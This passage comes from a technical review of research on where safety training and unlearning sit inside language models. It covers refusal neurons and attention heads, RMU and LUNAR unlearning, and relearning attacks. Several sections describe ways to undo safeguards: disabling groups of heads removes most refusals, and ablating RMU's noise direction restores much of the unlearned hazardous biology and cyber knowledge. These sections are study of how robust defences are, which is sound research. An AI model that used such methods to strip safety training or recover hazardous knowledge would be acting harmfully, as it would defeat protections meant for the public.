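The experiment is weaker evidence about where alignment changed the model. The aligned model had already processed each request, so the patched activations could have transferred its decision, much as the original Zephyr supplied the answers in Sharma and Trivedi's patching test. In Llama-2 and Mistral, most of the top neurons were in the deep layers, where much of this processing is already done. The training method also could change only the MLPs, so the result can't show whether ordinary safety training would also rely on attention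 heads. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that full fine-tuning may behave differently.

The 20,000 neurons are a small share of the network, but that is still a large number for a component described as "small", and this test doesn't show that a handful of them controls the rest.

### Gate and amplifier heads

Models have fewer attention heads than neurons, and researchers can search for a sequence of heads that pass a signal along. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for such a sequence in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, using harmful requests and topics politically censored in China. Each sensitive prompt had a matched control on an ordinary subject.

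Frank tested ten attention heads in Qwen3-8B by swapping their states between the paired prompts and measuring how likely the model was to give the control prompt's answer. Copying the state of head 17 in layer 17 from the control run made that answer more likely after the sensitive prompt, and the reverse copy made it less likely after the control prompt. This head had the strongest combined effect of the ten, and none of 10,000 random simulations matched it. Ranking heads by their direct contribution to refusal words would have missed it, because it ranked only 292nd out of 1,152 on that measure.

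The swap still had very little effect, closing only 1.1% of the gap between the two prompts in one direction and opening 0.3% in the other. The corresponding heads had a larger effect in Phi (3.4% and 3.3%) and Gemma (8.5% and 1.3%), but none accounted for more than a small part of the gap.

Frank calls this head a gate. On politically sensitive prompts it attends mainly to the sensitive words, and on the controls to punctuation. Later heads, the amplifiers, attend mostly to formatting and position, and strengthen the signal towards refusal. If they depend on the gate, then switching it off should reduce their direct contributions to refusal. This happened in five of six later heads tested in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma, with 95% confidence intervals entirely below zero. The table shows the largest fall in each model and the one head whose contribution clearly rose:

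| Later head | Change with gate off | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, layer 22, head 7 | −0.028 | −0.037 to −0.020 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 22, head 6 | +0.018 | +0.013 to +0.024 |
| Phi-4-mini, layer 29, head 18 | −0.257 | −0.339 to −0.180 |
| Phi-4-mini, layer 16, head 13 | +0.060 | +0.016 to +0.104 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 15, head 2 | −0.010 | −0.012 to −0.008 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 15, head 7 | +0.003 | +0.002 to +0.005 |

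Switching off any head might disturb the ones after it. In a small control on 20 pairs, removing the Qwen gate reduced the later contributions by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for ten random heads at similar depths. The most disruptive random head reached 7.7%, so the gate had a larger effect than any of them, but not by a wide margin.

These measurements don't show whether the model stops refusing, so Frank disabled groups of heads in Phi and had people label the answers without knowing which heads were off. The unmodified model refused all 33 requests in the sample. It refused 32 with the gate disabled, and 30 with a group of five heads in the gate's layer disabled. Disabling ten heads spread across several layers reduced refusals to eight. Disabling an older selection of 26 heads left 14 refusals, so the number of disabled heads can't explain the result. In an automated test on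 Gemma, disabling a group of heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30.

Frank concludes that the gate is "an upstream trigger, not a self-contained refusal mechanism". The evidence supports this, because switching off the gate alone doesn't revive the suppressed answers. The gate therefore fails premise 3, and the group of ten heads is a better candidate for a suppression component in Phi. In Qwen, a search limited to heads would also miss the MLPs, which supply about 23% of the direct contribution to refusal.

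### Why methods name different parts

Published counts of the neurons that carry safety training range from tens of thousands down to one. Chen and colleagues patched 20,000 neurons, while Kazemi and colleagues report single neurons that causally affect refusal and are already present in base models.

Some of this disagreement comes from differing definitions of a safety neuron. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes two in common use. Under the first, which Chen and colleagues used, a safety neuron responds differently to harmful prompts in an aligned model than in an unaligned one. Under the second, it responds to harmful prompts but not to benign ones within a single model. A neuron that already responded only to harmful prompts before alignment, and did not change, would meet only the second definition. A neuron whose response to every prompt changed during alignment would meet only the first. The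 first definition is closer to measuring what safety training added, but neither requires that disabling the neuron stops refusal.

Safety neurons may also have other functions. Chen and colleagues trained a model to be helpful instead of harmless and found about 15,000 neurons that were selected for both helpfulness and safety. The researchers then copied the helpful model's activations for these shared neurons into the safe model. In Llama-2, this made the safe model's answers more helpful and much less safe. The same neurons evidently affect both helpfulness and safety, with different activations for each, so calling them safety neurons is a little misleading.

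In *NeuronTune*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller overlap using another method. They chose one set of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by their effect on the probability of safe answers under attack, and another by their effect on the probability of good answers to ordinary questions. With up to 2,000 neurons in each set, between 64 and 104 appeared in both. This is more than chance, since two random sets of 2,000 would share only about nine. Both kinds of neuron were spread over all 32 layers.

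Which components a method finds also depends on the prompts used. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran four localization methods, which look for individual weights, neurons, layers or LoRA weights, on ten sets of harmful prompts each. They couldn't reproduce the published results for layers. For the other methods, they divided the number of parts found with all ten prompt sets by the number found with at least one, so identical selections would score 1. The neuron method scored between 0.48 and 0.62, depending on the model, but only 0.14 to 0.19 after they removed neurons that also mattered for ordinary prompts.

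These scores understate how much the selections overlap, because a neuron has to appear in all ten to count as shared. Suppose each selection has 100 neurons, of which 66 are the same every time and the other 34 are unique to that selection. The score would be 66 / (66 + 340), or 0.16. The result is therefore strong evidence against a fixed set of neurons that any collection of harmful prompts would reveal, but many of the same neurons could still appear in every selection. It also doesn't conflict with the 95% overlap that Chen and colleagues found, because they varied the random seed and kept the prompts the same.

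Removing one component can cause others to compensate for it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched repeatedly for such backups in ten models that accept both text and images. They replaced each candidate neuron's activation with its average on safe requests, and kept the neurons for which this lowered the probability of a refusal significantly more than it did for control neurons. They then held these neurons at their safe averages and searched again, for three rounds in total. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rounds found 76, 22 and then 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38% to 78% of the final set, which ranged from 48 to 130 neurons.

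Disabling the full set lowered the refusal rate for harmful text requests by 9 to 33 percentage points on prompts like those used in the search, and by 2 to 21 points on a different benchmark. In many of the models, most refusals remained, so even three rounds of searching probably missed many relevant neurons. The search also scored only the first token of the answer, which made it more likely to find neurons that produce a stock opening such as "I cannot". In some models, disabling the neurons mostly removed these phrases, and the model still refused using different wording.

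Negative results are hard to interpret when other parts of a model can take over for a disabled one, because a part can matter even if disabling it alone changes almost nothing. The Phi gate could be such a part. Repeating the search with the gate switched off would help show whether other heads had taken over, but Frank didn't do this.

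## Unlearning by scrambling activations at one layer

RMU is an unlearning method that replaces a model's internal state on hazardous text with noise. It is easier to study than refusal because its designers chose the layer, the weights and the noise vector, whereas researchers who study refusal have to search for what safety training changed. RMU is therefore a good way to test how much of an ability returns when researchers disable a suppression component in a known location.

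### The two losses of RMU

Before training starts, RMU picks a layer and draws a random vector u of length 1, which stays fixed from then on. Let h(t) be the residual stream after that layer at token t, and h₀(t) the same state in the original model. Li and colleagues combine two losses:

forget loss = average over hazardous text of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over ordinary text of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

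total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the forget loss pulls the state at every hazardous token towards the same point, c·u. The experiments on Zephyr-7B used layer 7, a target length c of 6.5 and a weight α of 1,200. Those on the larger Yi-34B used layer 15 and a target length of 300.

Training updates only the MLPs in the chosen layer and the two before it. All later layers in Zephyr are therefore unchanged, as is any knowledge stored in them. Li and colleagues found that updating three layers was enough, so they limited the update to save memory. They acknowledged that RMU perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes so little of the model.

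The direction of u hardly matters. An earlier version of the method steered the model's hidden states on hazardous text in a direction meant to represent a novice in the subject. The team switched to a random direction after finding that the effect came from increasing the norm of the states.

*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) splits the forget loss into two parts: the distance between the average hazardous state and the target, and the spread of the states around their average. The loss is zero only when both parts are zero, which requires all hazardous states to be at a single point. The paper describes this collapse as the most extreme way to make a state independent of the next token.

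Li and colleagues used encyclopaedia articles as the ordinary text because retain sets on neighbouring subjects could have retaught the models the unlearned material. Without text on those subjects to separate harmless knowledge from hazardous knowledge, the models also lost much of their knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

### Why the answers become nonsense

Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, worked out what the unchanged later layers do with such a state. They assume that unlearning succeeds almost completely, so that every hazardous token has the state c·u + ε, where ε is a small random error. If g stands for the later layers and W for the final matrix, the scores for the next token are approximately

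scores ≈ W g(c·u) + W J ε

where J describes how the output of g changes in response to small changes in its input. The first term is the same for every hazardous prompt and the second is noise. A question whose right answer is A and another whose right answer is C therefore get nearly the same scores, and the model's choice no longer depends on what it was asked.

This explains why the answers lose their connection to the question, but it doesn't show that the model becomes less confident, because W g(c·u) could strongly favour one token. Huu-Tien and colleagues measured the highest score at each of 30 generated tokens on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions. These scores were generally lower in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B than in the original, and they fell in a narrower range. The highest score is an imperfect measure of confidence, since probabilities depend on the differences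 between scores, but the result is consistent with the model's nonsensical output.

The same reasoning explains some of RMU's apparent robustness. One common attack searches for a string of text to append to a prompt, using gradients to choose each replacement token. If the state at layer 7 is nearly the same whatever the prompt contains, the gradients are close to zero and can't guide the search. Li and colleagues tried the attack on one prompt from each subject. It succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500. This is only weak evidence that the knowledge was gone, because the attack could fail for lack of useful gradients even if the knowledge remained.

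Their probing result has a similar weakness. Linear probes fitted to the RMU models' activations picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance at any layer, which the team took as evidence that RMU does more than hide information. But knowledge in the later layers' weights appears in the activations only if those layers receive a usable input, so a probe can fail even when the weights that hold the knowledge are intact.

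### Removing the noise direction

If RMU mostly adds noise, subtracting the noise should restore the knowledge. Arditi, who led the refusal-direction paper, and a co-author tested this on the RMU version of Zephyr-7B. *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them* (duahaulaplanh, 2026) later repeated the test on another model.

Arditi and a co-author ran hazardous prompts through the original and unlearned models and compared the residual streams at the last token. The streams began to differ sharply at the output of layer 7, where the forget loss applies. The length of the unlearned model's residual stream vector also jumped there. The researchers estimated the noise direction by averaging the difference between the two models' vectors. They computed one direction for biology and another for cybersecurity, then ablated both throughout the network.

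After ablation, the model again wrote coherent text on hazardous subjects, and its internal states again resembled the original's in direction and length. On WMDP, ablation recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. Based on the scores Li and colleagues published for this model, that would raise accuracy from 31% to about 54% in biology (the original scored 64%) and from 28% to about 35% in cybersecurity (the original scored 44%).

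Ablation probably works so well because each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before reading it. Suppose the useful part of a state has length 1 and the noise, at right angles to it, has length 6.5. Rescaling the whole state to length 1 shrinks the useful part to 1/√(1 + 6.5²), or about 0.15. Removing the noise restores the useful part to length 1.

The recovery also shows that RMU falls well short of its objective. If every hazardous state were c·u plus a small random error, ablating u would leave only the error, and the later layers would receive no information about the prompt. The states must still contain a good deal of that information, so the assumption behind Huu-Tien and colleagues' derivation is only roughly true for this model.

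Ablation restored coherence more fully than knowledge. On one question about viruses, the original model named a specific mutation, while the ablated model replied fluently that none was known. A test of coherence alone would have overstated how much knowledge had returned.

### The part that ablation leaves suppressed

Arditi and a co-author concluded that RMU works at two levels. The shallow part is the noise, which ablation removes. The deeper part is whatever prevents ablation from closing the remaining 29% of the biology gap and 55% of the cybersecurity gap.

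They suggested that training had repurposed some neurons. RMU's code changes only the second matrix of each MLP, which holds the neurons' output vectors, and leaves the matrix that determines when they activate unchanged. Training can therefore write the noise most easily through neurons that already respond to hazardous text, but those neurons may previously have contributed something the model needed to answer.

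Whether this causes lasting damage depends on how training changes a neuron's output vector. Suppose a neuron originally writes (1, 2), where the first coordinate lies along the noise direction. If training only adds noise, the neuron might write (9, 2), and ablating the noise direction leaves (0, 2), which is most of its old contribution. If training instead turns the vector towards the noise, the neuron might write (9, 0.5), and ablation leaves only (0, 0.5). The forget loss favours the second kind of change because it penalises everything in the state other than c·u. The suggestion is therefore plausible, but the researchers' preliminary checks were inconclusive.

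The repeat by duahaulaplanh used Gemma-2-2B, with one direction averaged from the two subjects, and added a control that ablated a random direction at right angles to it:

| Gemma-2-2B | WMDP, biology | WMDP, cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.8% | 34.9% | 49.7% |
| RMU | 25.6% | 26.8% | 43.4% |
| Noise direction ablated | 50.6% | 32.2% | 47.3% |
| Random direction ablated | 25.2% | 26.7% | 43.7% |

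Ablating the noise direction recovered about three quarters of the gap in biology and two thirds in cybersecurity. Ablating the random direction recovered nothing, so the effect is specific to the noise direction. The cybersecurity figure is less certain because the whole gap is only eight points. MMLU scores also rose, which suggests that RMU had been adding noise to the activations for some ordinary questions.

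The directions for biology and cybersecurity had a cosine similarity above 0.8 at many layers, which duahaulaplanh interprets as a single mechanism for both subjects. Much of the similarity may come from the method, because Li and colleagues draw every entry of u from between 0 and 1, and two long vectors drawn independently in this way have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. If both subjects used the same u, that alone would make their directions similar. The two directions also weren't interchangeable, since ablating the biology direction recovered only 34% of the cybersecurity gap, while ablating the cybersecurity direction recovered 85%.

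Using a sparse autoencoder, duahaulaplanh found the features that contribute most to the noise direction. In the original model, these were general features for subjects such as programming and statistics, but in the RMU model they included features for infectious diseases and medical imaging. This fits the idea that neurons that recognise the subject now produce the noise. Some biological features remained active after ablation, but removing the strongest of them raised the biology score by only one point, so the deeper part is still largely unexplained.

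duahaulaplanh attributes that part to changes spread across the weights. It is only a remainder, though, so it also includes any noise that a slightly inaccurate direction fails to remove and any harm done by the ablation itself. The choice of direction clearly matters, since the averaged direction recovered only 66% of Gemma's cybersecurity gap, well below the 85% for the direction computed from cybersecurity questions alone. Some of what looks like deeper unlearning may therefore be error in estimating the direction.

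### LUNAR

RMU leaves a model babbling about the subjects it has unlearned. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, instead redirect its activations so that it says it doesn't know. They start from a set of reference prompts that the model already declines to answer, either harmful requests or questions about invented things such as imaginary countries. At a chosen layer, they compute

r = mean MLP output on reference prompts − mean MLP output on the forget set

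They then train only the second matrix of the layer's MLP, the down-projection, so that the MLP outputs its old value plus r on the forget set and its old value on the retain set. They choose the layer by looking for answers that resemble a plain statement of ignorance and don't give an unrelated reason, such as that the request is dangerous.

This objective almost dictates a small edit. Let a be the vector of neuron activations that the matrix multiplies. The change to the matrix, ΔW, should produce r on forget-set text and nothing on other text. A change of the form

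ΔW = r vᵀ, which gives ΔW a = r (v·a),

does this if v·a is close to 1 on forget-set text and close to 0 elsewhere. It has rank one, because every output it adds lies along r. Shen and colleagues derive an exact formula for the best matrix, and apart from a term that stabilises the calculation, the change it makes has this form.

The team tested LUNAR mainly on invented facts, such as the dates of contracts between fictitious companies. Their deviation score combines word overlap with the correct answers on the forget set, which should be low, and on the retain set, which should be high. A perfect score is 0. In Llama-2-7B, LUNAR scored 7.8 on the contracts and DPO scored 22.8. A model trained without the forgotten contracts scored 34.1, because its guesses shared some words with the correct answers. A model can therefore improve its score by declining to answer, so a good score is little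 evidence that the knowledge has gone.

Shen and colleagues also tried to undo the method by subtracting r from the activations at the edited layers. This recovered nothing in Llama-2 and Gemma models, and in Qwen2-7B the overlap with the correct answers reached only 0.16 out of 1. They suggest that many states lead to a refusal, while recalling a precise fact requires an exact state, which the subtraction doesn't restore. But if training moved the activations by more or less than r, subtracting r would miss the original state even if the knowledge was intact. Later work found that LUNAR's change was nearly rank one and that other interventions could reverse it.

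LUNAR's target is the old output plus a constant, so a model that meets it perfectly still has all the old information at that layer, whereas RMU's target does not depend on the old state. A deeper part that survives ablation is therefore more likely with RMU than with LUNAR.

### Localized by design

Finding the suppression component in these models largely means finding what the loss function put there. With c fixed at 6.5, RMU worked on Zephyr only in layers 3 to 10, because the states in later layers were already longer than the target and hardly moved during training. Huu-Tien and colleagues solved this by making the target five times as long as the original state. In Mistral-7B, this adaptive version lowered the biology score from 67.3% to 26.3% when applied at layer 7 and to 27.4% at layer 17, while MMLU fell by no more than three points. Researchers can therefore put the component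 that suppresses the same knowledge at either layer, so its location doesn't indicate where the knowledge is.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes a newer method of this kind, which redirects hazardous text by adding or removing the direction for a chosen concept. The paper acknowledges that this may be "superficial masking" that leaves the knowledge in the weights.

There is some evidence that unlearning also concentrates its effects when the loss doesn't specify a direction. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, sorted the directions in Llama-3.1-8B's MLP activations by how much the activations vary along each. Gradient ascent, whose loss depends only on the output, changed the activations mostly along the leading directions. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on some of the forgotten material often reversed more than 90% of the change along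 those directions and much less along the others. The team reports the same pattern for other unlearning losses.

This is very different from finding a single suppression direction. Activations already vary most along the leading directions, so almost any change to the weights would have much of its effect there. Xiao and colleagues also didn't ablate these directions to see whether the knowledge returned. They modified RMU to avoid the leading directions, but this alone hardly helped. After fine-tuning on 80% of the forgotten cybersecurity questions, accuracy on the other 20% was 53.9%, compared with 54.6% for ordinary RMU. The modification helped more when they also filtered the leading directions out of the gradients. Accuracy was then 43.3%, compared with 50.5% with the filter alone.

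The results for RMU and LUNAR are therefore only weak evidence about whether other training creates a small suppression component. Refusal training can create one without anyone specifying it, and gradient ascent and NPO might too, but researchers would have to find it without knowing the layer or the direction in advance. Removing it would probably restore only part of the lost ability, since removing a known noise direction from Zephyr recovered less than half of its lost cybersecurity score.

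## Neurons that hide knowledge after unlearning

The loss functions of RMU and LUNAR specify where the suppression goes, while those of gradient ascent and NPO specify only what the model should stop saying. Training with the latter could weaken the neurons that support the answer, which would erase the knowledge, or it could leave them alone and strengthen other neurons that push the answer down, which would only hide it. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that common unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge, and calls the strengthened neurons spurious unlearning neurons. If this is right, unlearning creates a suppression component unintentionally.

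### Lost support and added opposition

Yang and colleagues give every neuron an attribution score for the right answer y to a question x:

A = h × ∂P(y|x)/∂h

Here h is the neuron's activation, and the second factor, the gradient, is the rate at which the answer's probability changes as h rises. Switching the neuron off changes the probability by roughly −A. If the activation is 2 and the gradient is −0.05, A is −0.1, so switching off the neuron should raise the probability by about 0.1. The team uses "neuron" more broadly than usual, for any single number that an MLP or an attention matrix produces.

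Each neuron has a score at every token. The team took its highest and lowest scores for each question, before and after unlearning, and averaged the changes over the forget set:

lost positive influence = average of (highest score before − highest score after)

added negative influence = average of (lowest score before − lowest score after)

If a neuron's highest score falls from 0.10 to 0.08 and its lowest from −0.02 to −0.12, it has lost 0.02 of positive influence and gained 0.10 of negative influence. The researchers ranked the neurons on each measure and added up the largest changes. In Llama-3.2 3B, most unlearning methods increased negative influence more than they reduced positive influence.

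Gradient difference (GD) combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The team found that GD added negative influence mainly in the attention query and key matrices. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each earlier token, so changing these matrices could stop the head from retrieving a fact that the model still stores. Positive influence fell only in the last layers.

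The comparison is biased towards finding inhibitors, however. The team counts positive influence as falling to zero at most, while negative influence can grow without limit. A subtler problem is that the gradient of a probability depends on how confident the model is. If P is the logistic function of some score s, then

∂P/∂h = P(1 − P) × ∂s/∂h

The factor P(1 − P) is 0.0475 when P is 95% and 0.21 when P is 30%. A fall in P from 95% to 30% would therefore make every attribution more than four times as large, even if each neuron affected the score as before. This might also explain why positive attributions rose after GD, which surprised the team.

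Another of their tests avoids this problem. They passed the model's intermediate states through its final matrix and checked whether the right answer got a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. In layers 18 to 27 of the GD model, the right answer got the higher probability only about 20% of the time, so always picking the less likely answer would have been correct about 80% of the time. The model evidently still distinguished the right answer from the wrong one and lowered the right answer's probability.

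Yang and colleagues never switch off the neurons they identify, in the main experiments or the appendix. Attribution estimates the effect of one neuron at a time, and the estimate can be poor for a large change or for many neurons together. Testing premise 3 requires disabling the inhibitors and checking whether the answers return, as other researchers have done by pruning weights that inhibit WMDP knowledge.

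An earlier study, *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), describes patching activations and restoring original weights one part at a time in Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B after unlearning with DPO and GD. According to Lee, Kim and Jo's summary in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), the suppression was instead in the final layers' MLP neurons, where unlearning had changed how strongly the neurons activate but left their output vectors intact. The two findings could reflect the same process, since a head that no longer fetches a fact also changes the input to later MLPs.

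### Unlearning with a penalty on inhibitors

If re-fine-tuning revives knowledge by removing an added inhibitor, unlearning that adds no inhibitor should resist it. Yang and colleagues tested this prediction with a method called SSIUU, which adds a penalty to the GD loss:

loss = GD loss + λ × sum of (A now − A at the previous step)²

The sum covers the weights with negative attribution. To save computation, the team calculates each weight's attribution as its value times its gradient. The penalty grows when these weights suppress the answer more strongly, so training has to lower the answer's probability mainly by weakening the weights that support it.

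They tested the method on FaithUn, a set of 664 three-option questions about celebrities. They unlearned 5% of the questions, stopped when accuracy fell to the level of guessing, and kept only those the model now got wrong, so accuracy started at 0%. They then retrained each model either on 10% or 30% of these questions, testing it on the rest, or on 1,000 Alpaca examples. The table gives the highest accuracy during retraining, averaged over three runs. It includes KLUE, a localized method that applies GD to only 10% of the MLP neurons, chosen for their role in the target knowledge.

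| Method | Llama-3.2, 10% | Llama-3.2, 30% | Llama-3.2, Alpaca | Qwen-2.5, 10% | Qwen-2.5, 30% | Qwen-2.5, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% | 27.8% | 42.9% | 23.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% | 23.3% | 47.9% | 18.2% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% | 42.1% | 46.7% | 23.8% |
| KLUE | 57.1% | 63.0% | 28.3% | 33.3% | 47.9% | 22.7% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 4.8% | 29.4% | 13.0% |

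The comparison between GD and SSIUU is the most informative, because the methods differ only in the penalty. After retraining on 10% of the questions, Llama scored 48.1% without the penalty and 14.8% with it, while Qwen scored 27.8% and 4.8%. When the penalty's strength, λ, was a tenth of the chosen value, the model was still highly vulnerable, and at ten times that value it began to lose other knowledge.

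NPO came close to SSIUU in Llama without a penalty on inhibitors. The forget set has only about 33 questions, and excluding those the model still got right and those used for retraining probably left only 15 to 20 in many of the tests. The 3.5-point difference between the methods is therefore about one question at most. NPO did much worse in Qwen after retraining on 30% of the questions, but the Llama result shows that a model can resist retraining without the penalty.

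Many of these scores may not reflect any revival. With three options, a model that had lost the knowledge and guessed again would get about a third of the questions right. Every Alpaca score in the table is at or below that level, as are the scores for NPO and SSIUU in Llama. The tests are small enough that luck could also explain some of the scores in the 40s, but scores above 60% are much harder to explain that way. Plain gradient ascent, which is not in the table, did score well above chance on Alpaca, reaching 63.6% in Qwen.

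TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors, doesn't have this problem because the model has to write out its answers. The team first taught Llama-3.2 the answers, then made it unlearn 40 of the 4,000 questions and measured the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones. Retraining on 10% of the unlearned questions recovered 96% of the gap after DPO, 97% after RMU, 37% after GD and 19% after SSIUU. Retraining on Alpaca recovered no more than 10% after any method. The penalty therefore roughly halved GD's recovery but didn't prevent it, and removing inhibitors can explain at most part of retraining's effect. NPO collapsed on this dataset, so the team could not compare it with SSIUU.

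### Attributions after retraining

Yang and colleagues also compared attributions in Llama before and after retraining on 10% of the celebrity questions. The correlation was 0.73 for gradient ascent, which recovered 68.4% accuracy, and 0.99 for SSIUU. They conclude that retraining disrupts the spurious unlearning neurons. But when a model's answers change, its attributions usually change too, whatever the cause. The correlation also doesn't closely track recovery, since it was about the same for GD as for NPO (0.87), although GD's recovery was more than twice as large.

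If retraining disabled the inhibitors, their negative attributions should shrink. In the GD model, positive and negative attributions instead competed more strongly after retraining. It looks more like the ability grew until it outweighed a suppression component that was still active, although changes in the model's confidence could again have distorted the scores. In the small networks of *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, recovery after unrelated fine-tuning involved all neurons, regardless of which concepts they helped to encode. This is also evidence against the idea that retraining only has to switch off a few inhibitors.

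### Restoring internal features

Researchers can test for hidden knowledge without retraining by restoring the original internal features. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 unlearning methods this way, but in image classifiers rather than language models. Each classifier had to forget one class, either birds or petrol pumps.

The team used sparse autoencoders to find 20 features for birds and 40 for petrol pumps. In the original classifiers, ablating these features lowered accuracy on the target class by 83 to 99 points and left the other classes almost unchanged. The team then ran each image through the original and unlearned models and replaced each of these features in the unlearned model with

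restored value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

Eight of the 12 methods had restored accuracy above 80% at one or more layers for both classes. The other four held up better:

| Method | Highest accuracy after restoration, birds | Highest accuracy after restoration, petrol pumps |
|---|---|---|
| EU-K | 0% | 0% |
| Bad-T | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| CF-K | 27.2% | 0.2% |
| SSD | 48.3% | 38.6% |

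Jang and colleagues interpret high restored accuracy as evidence that a method only suppressed the class. But one of the eight restorable methods was their control, a pretrained model fine-tuned again without any images of the target class. Its accuracy rose from 0% to 99.6% on birds and 99.0% on petrol pumps. The team plausibly attributes this to general visual features from pretraining. High restored accuracy therefore isn't evidence that unlearning hid something, since a model that never learned the class in fine-tuning can also reach it.

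The multiplier of 10 further weakens the test. If a feature has a value of 1 in the original model and 0.2 in the unlearned one, the restored value is 8.2, more than eight times its original value. The original model also supplies the information that the image shows a bird, much as the original Zephyr supplied answers to the RMU model. Samanta and colleagues recommend also testing such interventions on inputs without the target, which here would mean checking whether the restored classifier wrongly labels other images as birds. Jang and colleagues report restored accuracy only for the forgotten class.

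If restoration doesn't bring the knowledge back, that isn't clear evidence that it was deleted either. EU-K resets whole layers, and if these include the layers that read the restored features, the model may fail because it can no longer use those features.

Lee and colleagues designed a better-controlled test of whether an unlearned language model still holds the knowledge. They patch the unlearned model's state at one layer into the original model and measure how much the log-probability of the right answer falls. They then divide this by the fall when the state comes from a model that never saw the forgotten facts. The ratio is 0 if the knowledge is intact at that layer and 1 if the state is no more useful than the comparison model's. The final score is the average ratio over the layers that carry the knowledge. Models that had never seen 10% of the forget set scored 0.10 to 0.15, and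 models that had never seen 50% scored 0.46 to 0.50, close to the fraction they had missed. The test can show that knowledge remains inside a model, but not what keeps it out of the output.

### Unlearning at the source of a fact

Unlearning could avoid creating inhibitors by changing the weights that hold a fact. Guo and colleagues tried this in *Mechanistic Unlearning* with facts about which sport an athlete plays. They trained probes on each layer and found that the probes could read the sport much more easily between layers 2 and 7 of Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They took the MLPs in these layers to be where the models look up the fact, and edited them. For comparison, they also edited components chosen by their effect on the output. These components mostly pass the fact on.

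Both kinds of edit worked in the original question format. But when the team made models forget that certain athletes play basketball and then asked multiple-choice questions, models edited in the lookup layers gave the forgotten answer 11.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for one of the output-based edits. Separately, the team taught models the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, then retrained them on the true sport for half of those athletes. For the other half, the models went back to the correct answer in about 20% of cases after lookup edits and in up to 63% after output-based edits.

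This fits the idea that knowledge returns easily if unlearning leaves its source intact. It is weaker evidence that localization itself helps, because models edited without localization, or in randomly chosen components, were competitive with the lookup edits on the retraining test. The main lesson may be that output-based localization concentrates training in the wrong place. Results on a second dataset were inconclusive because retraining recovered no more than 7% after any kind of edit.

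*TULIP* (2026) supports the distinction between looking up a fact and passing it on. Its experiments patch states into a model that never learned the fact, so that model can't supply the answer itself. Past a certain layer, it could finish the answer just as well as a model that had learned the fact. Unlearning should therefore target the earlier computation that forms the fact. But this layer varied widely between inputs, so a fixed range such as layers 2 to 7 will probably be wrong for some facts.

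Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, tested a localized method, LOCUS, on hazardous knowledge. They swapped activations between hazardous prompts and matched harmless ones to find the modules with the most effect on the right answer. They then changed these modules so that they respond less to directions that distinguish the two kinds of prompt, and trained about 1% of the weights further to forget. To test for revival, they retrained the unlearned models with LoRA on 100 questions from the biology part of WMDP. The table gives accuracy on that part of the benchmark after each number of steps, with global gradient ascent (GA), which can change every weight, for comparison:

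| Model and method | 0 steps | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GA | 38.9% | 52.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, LOCUS | 37.8% | 40.1% | 44.5% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 64.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, GA | 38.6% | 50.1% | 57.8% | 60.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, LOCUS | 39.0% | 40.8% | 44.2% | 49.8% | 55.2% | 60.9% |
| Phi-4-mini, GA | 40.5% | 49.2% | 55.4% | 57.9% | 58.4% | 58.6% |
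| Phi-4-mini, LOCUS | 39.8% | 41.2% | 43.9% | 48.6% | 53.8% | 58.6% |

After 25 steps of retraining, the LOCUS models had recovered 22% to 25% of the gap, compared with 82% to 86% for GA. By 100 steps, the LOCUS models had recovered about three quarters and were still improving. Das and Roy therefore describe revival as delayed rather than prevented. Before retraining, a linear probe on the affected layers of Qwen3-8B picked the right answer about 31.5% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The later recovery suggests that the probe missed much of the surviving knowledge.

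It isn't clear that localization caused the delay. Das and Roy's chosen modules produced more forgetting than random sets of the same size, but they didn't retrain the models unlearned with random sets. They also chose modules by their effect on the output, an approach that wasn't very robust in Guo and colleagues' work, so the later stages of LOCUS may account for its advantage. LOCUS may also create a suppression component, because making modules less responsive to certain directions can hide knowledge that still exists elsewhere, and retraining could reverse that change.

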